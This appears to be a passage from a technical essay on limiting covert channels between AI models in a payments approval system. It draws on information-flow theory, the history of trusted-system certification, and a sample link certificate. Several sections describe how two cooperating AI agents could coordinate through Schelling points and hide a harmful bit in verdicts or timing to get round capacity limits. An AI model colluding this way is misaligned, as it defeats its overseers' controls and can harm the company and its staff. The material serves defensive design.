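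How much a short password can do depends on what it unlocks. Similarly, the people who design the payment system decide whether a yes can release €100 to a known supplier or the whole balance to a stranger. One bit can be enough to choose between two brands of paper or between solvency and bankruptcy. Because entropy doesn't measure that difference in harm, Touchette and Lloyd's inequality can't help the designers decide what a yes should be able to release.

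### Strategic confinement

A program that leaks data by accident has no particular reason to leak the most damaging part. Schroeder de Witt argues that two cooperating AI agents would. In his version of Lampson's problem, the customer can't write the bill herself, because it comes from a complicated proprietary program. She can check only that the amount looks plausible, so the service can hide a few bits in it for the owner. From there the argument runs as follows:

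1. The service and the owner both know a lot about the world, including which facts about a customer do the most damage. One such fact might be whether she is about to default on a loan.
2. Each can work out that the other knows this too. They therefore expect any signal to be about that fact, much as two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point.
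3. They have now agreed on a subject without sending a message, so the agreement has used none of the channel's capacity.
4. The channel has to carry only the answer, which may take a single bit.
5. That bit can be enough to set off a harmful action, such as calling in the loan.

The limit on the number of bits still holds, but the customer can no longer infer that the harm will be small.

Schroeder de Witt partly accepts the objection that this is just data compression with a codebook both sides already have. He is concerned because the agents decide what to keep according to the damage it can do.

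For the argument to apply to verdicts, the two models must also agree on which verdict carries the answer, and on whether a rejection means that the company can pay its staff or that it can't. If the proposer thinks both meanings are equally likely, it learns nothing from the verdict. Obvious choices may settle this too, since a rejection naturally suggests bad news and the first borderline draft of the month is a natural place for the signal. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models settled on the same conventions without an explicit agreement. He adds that, according to preliminary work, reliable coordination seems to depend on shared artefacts, common knowledge and repeated interaction, which the payments link provides every day.

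### When a limit on capacity does limit harm

Schroeder de Witt says that a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds. None of these conditions is easy to meet on the payments link.

The first condition is that the sender isn't strategic. The company could meet it by replacing the approver with a fixed rule that approves any draft the balance covers. But the proposer can still choose the question. If the payroll comes to €400,000, the proposer can submit a draft for that amount, and the rule will reject it only if the company can't pay its staff. An honest answer then reveals the most harmful fact in the record. For an approval-only link, the condition should therefore cover the proposer as well as the approver.

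The second condition is that the two parties lack the shared knowledge needed to single out a harmful fact. This is hard to show for two language models, because both were trained on many accounts of companies that ran out of money. Using a different base model for the approver helped prevent the transfer of traits in training, but it would do little here. The company would do better to keep the fact from the approver. An approver that sees the balance but not the size of the payroll can't be sure whether the staff will get paid, although it might make a good estimate if it knew the number of employees.

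The third is that the link's remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact. Ordinary limits can achieve this when the harm is spread over many bits. For example, 2,500 salaries take up 50,000 bits, so 20 verdicts can leak at most one salary's worth of information. A limit of 20 is therefore enough if the harm comes only from leaking most of the list. But the payroll fact has an entropy of at most one bit, and only 0.08 bit if the company runs short in one month out of a hundred, so a single verdict can reveal it.

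Even meeting the third condition may not be enough. If the company is as likely as not to be able to pay its staff, reversing one verdict in ten at random brings the channel's capacity below the one-bit entropy of that fact. But a proposer that knows the code will still be right 90% of the time, and suppliers would probably act on much weaker evidence. The company should use the stricter standard that Schroeder de Witt sets elsewhere in the paper, under which the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

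### Measuring a leak by what an adversary gains

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers who study information flow already knew that the size of a leak doesn't always match the harm it does. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that mutual information is an average, so it doesn't suit cases where an adversary sees only one output or a few. Min-entropy leakage does suit these cases, but only if the adversary wants to guess the entire secret in one try.

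Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced a more flexible measure called g-leakage. The analyst first writes a gain function, g(w,s), which gives the value to the adversary of making guess w when the secret is s. The value runs from 0 to 1. Before any verdicts, the most the adversary can expect to gain is

V_g(S) = max_w Σ_s P(s) g(w,s).

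After the verdicts, the adversary can pick the best guess for each possible sequence y:

V_g(S|Y) = Σ_y max_w Σ_s P(s) P(y|s) g(w,s).

The g-leakage is log₂ [V_g(S|Y)/V_g(S)].

Chatzikokolakis (2013), in *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, illustrates this with a database of 1,000 users who each have a random 10-bit password. A program picks a user at random and reveals that user's name and password. How much it has leaked depends on what the adversary wants:

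| What the adversary wants | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | g-leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every password | 1 in 2^10000 | 1 in 2^9990 | 10 bits out of 10,000 |
| One particular user's password | 1 in 1,024 | About 1 in 506 | 1.02 bits out of 10 |
| Any user's password | 1 in 1,024 | Certain | 10 bits out of 10 |

The leakage is 10 bits in both the first and last rows, because the chance of success rises by the same factor. For this reason, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, also look at the difference between the chances before and after the leak. This difference is practically zero in the first row and about 0.999 in the last.

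The company's 20-bit record shows the same contrast if each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A verdict that reveals the payroll fact doubles an adversary's chance of guessing the whole record, but only from about one in a million to two in a million. It also doubles the chance of guessing the payroll fact, from 50% to 100%.

No gain function can make the leakage larger than the channel's min-capacity, which is the highest min-entropy leakage for any starting odds. Alvim and colleagues call this the Miracle Theorem. It means that n verdicts can multiply any expected gain by at most 2^n, the same limit that applies to the chance of a correct guess. This is because an adversary who sees no verdicts can guess the whole sequence at random and act on it as an informed adversary would, and the guess will be right one time in 2^n. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) adds that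 some combination of starting odds and aims always reaches the min-capacity, so no lower limit would hold for every adversary.

So the number of bits still limits harm to some extent, despite Schroeder de Witt's argument. Even if cooperating agents pick the most damaging fact and any code they like, n verdicts can't multiply the expected gain by more than 2^n. Alvim and colleagues show that capacity also limits what an adversary can learn about secrets that aren't in the records but correlate with them, such as a planned merger. These limits protect a long key well, but not a fact with two equally likely answers, because one verdict can raise the chance of guessing it from 50% to 100%.

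The factor of 2^n also assumes that the adversary loses nothing by guessing wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company can't pay its staff. A trader can bet on this, winning €100,000 if the company can't pay and losing €20,000 if it can. Without further information, the bet loses €8,000 on average, so the trader stays out. If one bit reveals whether the company can pay, the trader bets only when the bet will win, and makes €10,000 on average. The trader's expected gain rises from zero, so the increase can't be expressed as a multiple. For facts like this one, the company should estimate the gain in euros.

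### A weak signal that leaves no doubt

Moskowitz and Kang analysed a database with a voting system much like an approval-only link. When a user called Low wants to update a record, everyone who holds a copy votes to commit the change or abort it. Low learns from a trusted program only whether the update went through. A more privileged user, High, can send Low a 1 by voting to abort, which always blocks the update. To send a 0, High votes to commit, but the update still fails if anyone else votes to abort.

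The system could therefore hide High's signal by making users abort more often at random. With 13 other users, the figures work out as follows:

| Chance that each user aborts | Capacity per update | Average number of attempts per update if nobody is signalling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 bit | About 5 |
| 30% | 0.005 bit | About 211 |

Moskowitz and Kang used this example to show how reducing capacity hurts performance. They didn't apply their small message criterion, which specifies how many bits may leak, how quickly and how accurately, but the result would have been worrying. An update can go through only if High voted for it, so Low can be certain how High voted after a single success. At the 10% setting, if High votes to commit 20 times in a row, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one update will succeed. Low can therefore learn a yes-or-no secret almost perfectly in 20 attempts,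 even though the average is only 0.15 bit.

They also suggested tightening the criterion when the information becomes more sensitive. The company could safely do this at fixed times, such as the last week of every month, but not whenever it was short of money, because the change would reveal the shortage.

### One bit per use and at most N uses

People who want to use a powerful AI without being manipulated by it have considered a similar budget. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends a way of using formal methods to make AI safe. In the debate about it, one suggested specification lets the AI communicate at most one bit per use. Someone would also have to limit the number of uses to some N, on the assumption that fewer than N bits can't manipulate a person.

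Nobody knows a good value for N. It would probably depend on the period, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute seem more dangerous than 1,000 in a year. Like copies of the proposer, AIs that could coordinate would have to share one budget. One suggestion is to use the first few bits to find out whether a larger N is safe, but this is circular if the answers come from the AI the budget is meant to restrain, because that AI could just answer yes.

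A psychological limit would also miss some of the harm. Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug is safe to give to everyone in a city, and the AI falsely answers yes. The answer does harm because the doctor had already decided what to do after a yes, even though it contains no argument and has no hidden effect on the doctor's mind.

For secrets, the company can use the factor of 2^N to choose N. If it accepts a one-in-a-billion chance that someone guesses a random 64-bit key, it can allow 34 verdicts, because the chance is then at most 1 in 2^30. For the payroll fact, even one verdict is too many.

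To limit influence, a user could write down in advance what to do after each possible sequence of answers. Ten yes-or-no answers allow at most 1,024 courses of action, which a team could check one by one. If all of them are acceptable, the AI can't cause an unacceptable result through its choice of answers, however clever it is. Thirty answers allow about a billion, too many to check without some simplifying rule. This approach fits Schroeder de Witt's advice to ask which actions remain possible and how bad they could be.

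Payments allow a simple rule of that kind. If the company pays only accounts already on file and never more than €50,000 a day in total, a dishonest approver and proposer can together misdirect at most €50,000 a day, however many bits they exchange. The cap doesn't stop a supplier from learning that the company can't pay its staff. To prevent that, the company must ensure that no verdict depends on whether it can pay them.

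## What trusted-system certification teaches about proving a link safe

The company can close side channels, release verdicts at fixed times, cap its payments and keep the most damaging facts away from the approver. But an insurer or a customer would have to take its word that it had. The US Defense Department had the same difficulty with operating systems in the early 1980s. Buyers could see whether a system had controls to separate secret from unclassified data, but not whether covert channels bypassed them. The department therefore published criteria and had evaluators check products against them.

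### The Orange Book's requirements

The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria appeared in August 1983 and became a department standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. Most people called them the Orange Book. They sorted systems into classes from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest. Only the top three classes required an analysis of covert channels, which Gligor wrote his guide to explain:

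- For class B2, the vendor had to search thoroughly for storage channels.
- For B3, it also had to search for timing channels.
- For A1, it had to use formal methods, such as noninterference analysis.

In all three classes, the vendor had to measure or estimate the highest rate of each channel it found, explain the drawbacks of restricting it, and test whether its countermeasures worked. The system had to be able to record events that could be used to exploit a storage channel. At B2, evaluators would have asked about the quota that the company's two models once shared, but not about how long the approver takes to answer.

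The Orange Book also included *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which called a rate above 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that, wherever possible, the system be able to audit any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second.

| Rate | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Data leaked in a day |
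|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 1.08 megabytes |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 10.8 kilobytes |
| 0.1 bit per second | 43 minutes | 1.08 kilobytes |
| 200 verdicts a day, evenly spread | 31 hours | 25 bytes |

The last row shows the company's link before it set any limit on verdicts. Even if the approver used every verdict to signal, the rate would be about 0.0023 bit per second, far too slow to need auditing under the guideline, but a single verdict could still reveal that the company can't pay its staff.

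Proctor and Neumann describe 1 bit per second as a limit that B2 systems had to meet, but Gligor points out that the rules allowed faster channels. He also found no specific policy behind the thresholds, and used two examples to show that the right limit depends on the data. In the first, a system holds 10,000 satellite images, and a channel of 10,000 bits per second leaks one image about every 200 seconds. Leaking even 0.2% of the images would take over an hour, and an audit would probably detect a channel used for that long, so Gligor considered the threat negligible. In the second, a system uses a new 64-bit key for each eight-hour session, and a channel of 0.1 bit per second leaks the key in under 11 minutes. He recommended a limit of about 0.002 bit per second, so that the session would end before the whole key leaked.

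Proctor and Neumann expected most security officers to worry about whether a secret leaked at all, as well as how quickly. One of their examples is a channel that delivers one bit about every 17 minutes and gets a quarter of the bits wrong. By repeating the answer to a yes-or-no question, a sender can still convey it with 99% confidence in about five hours. They accepted slow leaks only in special cases, such as when the data would no longer be secret by the time it leaked. They feared that developers would treat the standard's tolerance of slow leaks as an excuse for avoidable flaws.

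### What the rules left out

The criteria considered each channel separately. Suppose a system has 20 channels of 0.9 bit per second. Each is below the threshold of 1 bit per second, but a sender that used them together could reach 18 bits per second and leak a 256-bit key in about 14 seconds. Gligor advised vendors to add up the rates of channels that a sender could use at the same time, although the Orange Book neither required nor recommended this.

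The rules also required a system to be able to audit its storage channels, but they didn't require anyone to turn the auditing on. Even with a complete audit record, an auditor generally can't find out what leaked or distinguish real data from noise, because the sender can encrypt data before leaking them. According to Gligor, the only pattern that is clearly noise is a constant stream of zeros or ones, and a sender with several channels can disguise a message as that too. An auditor reading the approver's log would have the same trouble telling whether its borderline decisions carried a message.

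Capacity calculations normally apply to channels that can run indefinitely. Gligor thought a channel that closes after passing a fixed amount of data needed analysis only if that amount was large. On that view, an evaluator could ignore a channel that leaked the payroll fact once and then closed.

### What happened to the certified systems

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions. Only 15 were in classes that required covert-channel analysis: six at B2, five at B3 and four at A1. The government had expected vendors to start with the lower classes and work their way up, but few customers wanted the more secure products. IBM built Secure Xenix, the system whose channels Gligor measured, and then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it.

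The VAX security kernel is the best-known system to be cancelled before it was certified. Digital Equipment Corporation conceived it in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but full testing by outside customers started only in late 1989. By then, the computers it ran on were slower and more expensive than Digital's newer ones. Many customers had moved from shared machines to workstations, and the kernel didn't support Ethernet. Export controls would have made it hard to sell even to US allies. Its developers believed it could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, writes that the market was too small.

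The LOCK project left the best record of costs. It began in 1987 and had cost about $23 million by 1992. In *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, Richard Smith (2001) used the project's audited time sheets to calculate that formal specifications, proofs and checks against the code took 37,581 hours, which added 58% to the cost of the security-critical software.

This work uncovered 68% of the security flaws that the team found in LOCK's most critical mechanisms. But when the team turned LOCK into a product for exchanging email between networks, only 14% of all the flaws it found were detectable by formal methods. The proofs covered only properties that someone had written into the specification, mainly the separation of secrecy levels, so they couldn't reveal problems with performance or availability.

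LOCK never completed an A1 evaluation because its developer, a small new company, couldn't risk the expense. The company gave its specifications and analyses directly to customers, who used them to decide whether to approve the system. The email product cost about another $9 million and went into service in 1994. Smith names three products that completed A1 evaluations (Honeywell's SCOMP, Gemini's GEMSOS and Boeing's MLS LAN), but none found a market outside a narrow part of the defence sector.

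### The Common Criteria and separation kernels

In the late 1990s, an international scheme called the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart. Its seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how rigorously evaluators examined a product. Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) explains that suppliers can define their own security requirements. A buyer therefore has to check what the evaluators examined as well as how thoroughly. For example, the company could get a certificate for the format of its verdicts even if no one had examined their timing.

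Early versions of the Common Criteria had a separate requirement for covert-channel analysis at the higher levels. Version 3.1 (2006) was meant to cut activities that added little assurance. It has no separate requirement, and covert channels come under the general search for vulnerabilities.

The US National Security Agency tried to bring back stricter evaluation in 2007 with a standard for separation kernels. According to *Validation Report Separation Kernel Protection Profile 1.03*, a separation kernel's main function is to divide a system into partitions and allow only authorized information flows between them. That design would suit an approval-only link well, with each model in its own partition and a single permitted path for drafts and verdicts.

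Only one operating system, Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178, was ever certified under the standard, which the NSA withdrew in 2011. The NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* attributes the withdrawal to cost, complexity, scalability and the difficulty of maintaining assurance on complex commodity platforms. The agency still recommended separation kernels as a design, but wanted evidence about whole systems in their operating environments.

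In 2020, two vendors disagreed about how much the old certificate still mattered. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, which sells a competing kernel, told Aviation Today that, to his company's knowledge, nobody had maintained any certificate under the standard for nine years, so any flaws found since then would remain in the certified version. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills, which sells INTEGRITY-178, conceded this but called it irrelevant, because no public database listed a vulnerability in the product and the company gave customers updated evidence for newer versions. Both agreed that the certificate covered only the old version, so a customer running a newer one would be relying on Green Hills' updated evidence. In 2019, the countries that recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates had set a five-year limit on them.

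The US has since moved further from broad evaluations. Lipner reports that certified products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014, the US scheme announced that evaluating whole operating systems didn't improve security enough to justify the cost, and it switched to narrow tests of specific features. Europe still certifies this kind of product at a medium level. atsec's *Common Criteria Certificates* lists a separation kernel, L4Re, in April 2026 and a network guard from Arbit in November 2026. Both are at EAL4 with some additional requirements, below the EAL6 that INTEGRITY-178 had reached.

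### Guards between networks

A guard, such as the email product that grew out of LOCK, checks data before letting it pass between networks with different secrecy levels. Guards remove hidden or classified content from messages, but timing channels remain. *Covert Channels over Network Traffic* (Prendergast, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, covers the remedies.

He advises designers to assume that the channel has no noise, even if they have measured some. An adversary between the two ends could add noise during the measurement to make the channel look slower than it is. The company should therefore be wary of lowering its capacity estimate because its approver's response times vary randomly.

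Prendergast also recommends releasing messages only at fixed ticks. In his example, a link sends 100 messages per second on average and the receiver can distinguish ten different delays, so the delays alone can carry about 332 bits per second. If the guard releases messages only every 10 milliseconds, the limit falls to 100 bits per second, which is still at the edge of what the Orange Book called high. A limit of 1 bit per second would require a one-second tick, and 0.1 bits per second would require a ten-second tick.

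Limiting the number of messages also works, but it slows legitimate traffic by the same proportion. Prendergast suggests working out at the design stage how much traffic the link needs. For the company, this means deciding how many drafts need an approver who has confidential data.

### What carries over to AI components

LOCK contained something very close to an approval-only link. Before a program on the main computer could open a file, it needed permission from a separate coprocessor called SIDEARM, which held the access rules. The separate hardware made it harder for malicious users to tamper with the decisions. With the coprocessor, LOCK ran at about 97% of the speed of a comparable Unix system. SIDEARM approved or denied requests using fixed rules that the developers could write down and check.

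The Orange Book called for the trusted part of a system to be impossible to bypass, protected from tampering, and small enough for outsiders to examine. LOCK's trusted software had 115,887 lines of code, although fewer than 1,000 ran with the processor's full privileges. The program that releases the company's verdicts could be even smaller, because it only has to count the verdicts, hold each one until its release time, and turn anything other than "approve" into "reject".

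Gligor's rules for measurement also apply to AI components. A second team must be able to repeat every measurement, so the first team has to record the configuration. Even a change in memory size could alter the results on the systems he studied. Where the fastest time mattered, he recommended as many as a hundred thousand repetitions. The company should record the model version, the instructions, the sampling settings and the hardware. It should also state the residual capacity instead of just calling the link "secure", because a reader can compare a figure such as "at most 500 bits a year" with the secrets at stake.

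The scheme's proof that a component's design matches its policy is the part that doesn't carry over. The company can specify that the approver returns one of two answers, but nobody can fully specify how a language model should judge every possible invoice. For confidentiality, the company can avoid this problem by assuming the approver is hostile. A limit on the number of verdicts holds even if the approver uses every verdict to signal, so the proof only has to cover the release program.

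No such shortcut exists for integrity. The company uses an approver because it wants good judgments, and it can only estimate their quality by testing. Those tests apply to one version of the model. An operating system might keep a certificate for years, but a company may replace its model several times a year, and a provider may change a rented model without announcing it.

### The cost of proving the release program

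LOCK's proofs covered the design of its trusted software but not the code. Heiser and Elphinstone report that seL4 was the first operating-system kernel with a complete formal proof of its implementation, so a proof for a much smaller program is clearly feasible. Proving code used to be very slow, and specialists on one early project verified two to six lines per working day. At that rate, one person would need 83 to 250 working days to verify a 500-line release program.

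AI should greatly reduce this. In 2026, AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs of very large mathematical results within weeks. A proof checker works the same way whoever wrote the proof, so the company could accept a proof from an AI system it wouldn't trust to approve payments.

According to LOCK's records, the formal work took 37,581 hours: 21,635 on specifications and the supporting results that the proofs needed, 9,217 on matching the specifications to the code, and 6,729 on the proofs themselves. AI could do much of this work, but people would still have to decide whether the specification contained everything that mattered. If it described the content of the verdicts but not their timing, the checker would accept a correct proof even though the link could leak information through that timing. Smith concluded from LOCK that the value of formal methods depends on how many of a system's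 essential properties the specification covers.

A proof about a program also rests on assumptions about the hardware. If the release program waits for a fixed time but the network card sends long messages later than short ones, the proof won't reveal that. Making all verdicts the same length would fix this problem, and measurements on the real machine might reveal others.

### A certificate for the payments link

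Suppose the company has redesigned its system. An approver that sees only published payees handles routine drafts. About two unusual drafts per working day, or 500 a year, go to a second approver with confidential data. The company has removed the balance and the payroll from those data, leaving only its terms with other suppliers. The release program works as described above. A one-year certificate for the confidential approver's link might look like this:

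| Claim | Assumptions | Evidence | What voids the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approver can send the proposer at most 500 bits | No other path connects the two models; the choice of unusual drafts doesn't depend on the confidential data | Machine-checked proof of the release program; a list of channels that a second team has reproduced | A change to the program; a new shared account, log or tool |
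| The timing of verdicts adds nothing to the 500 bits | The models run on separate hardware; the release clock ignores the approver | 40,000 timing trials, repeated by a second team, with guesses no better than chance | New hardware or network equipment; a verdict released at the wrong time |
| Payments go only to accounts on file and total at most €50,000 a day | The bank enforces both limits; staff confirm new accounts by phone | Test payments that break each limit, all refused | A change in the bank's rules; an account added without a call |
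| The approver passes fewer than 1% of misleading drafts of the tested kinds | Real misleading drafts resemble the tested ones | 300 independent misleading drafts, none approved | A change to the model, its instructions or its data; a new kind of attack |

The 500 bits are enough to reveal 25 prices of 20 bits each. Before signing, staff would have to confirm that the company could tolerate this leak, and that no single fact in the supplier terms could do serious harm. They would also have to make sure that the proposer can't see whether the bank has completed a payment, since a refusal could reveal a low balance.

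The timing trials can't support the timing claim on their own. Even if the guesses were right exactly half the time in 40,000 trials, the true rate could be as high as 50.5%. On shared hardware, a proposer that timed its own calls ten times per second could then collect about 23,000 bits in a year. The claim therefore has to rest on the separate hardware, and the trials help catch mistakes in setting it up.

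The 1% figure comes from the sample size, because an approver that passed 1% of such drafts would have only about a 5% chance of rejecting all 300. An attacker who studies the approver may also find a kind of draft that nobody tested, so the payment limits don't depend on the approver's judgment.

The limits on bits and money still hold if the company replaces the approver's model, because neither limit assumes that the approver is honest or competent. The company only has to repeat the test with misleading drafts. If it rents the model, it should require a fixed version in its contract, or repeat the test on a schedule in case the provider has changed the model.

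After the 500th verdict, the release program should reject every further draft automatically until staff have reviewed the link. They can't reset the count while any of the same supplier terms are still in force.
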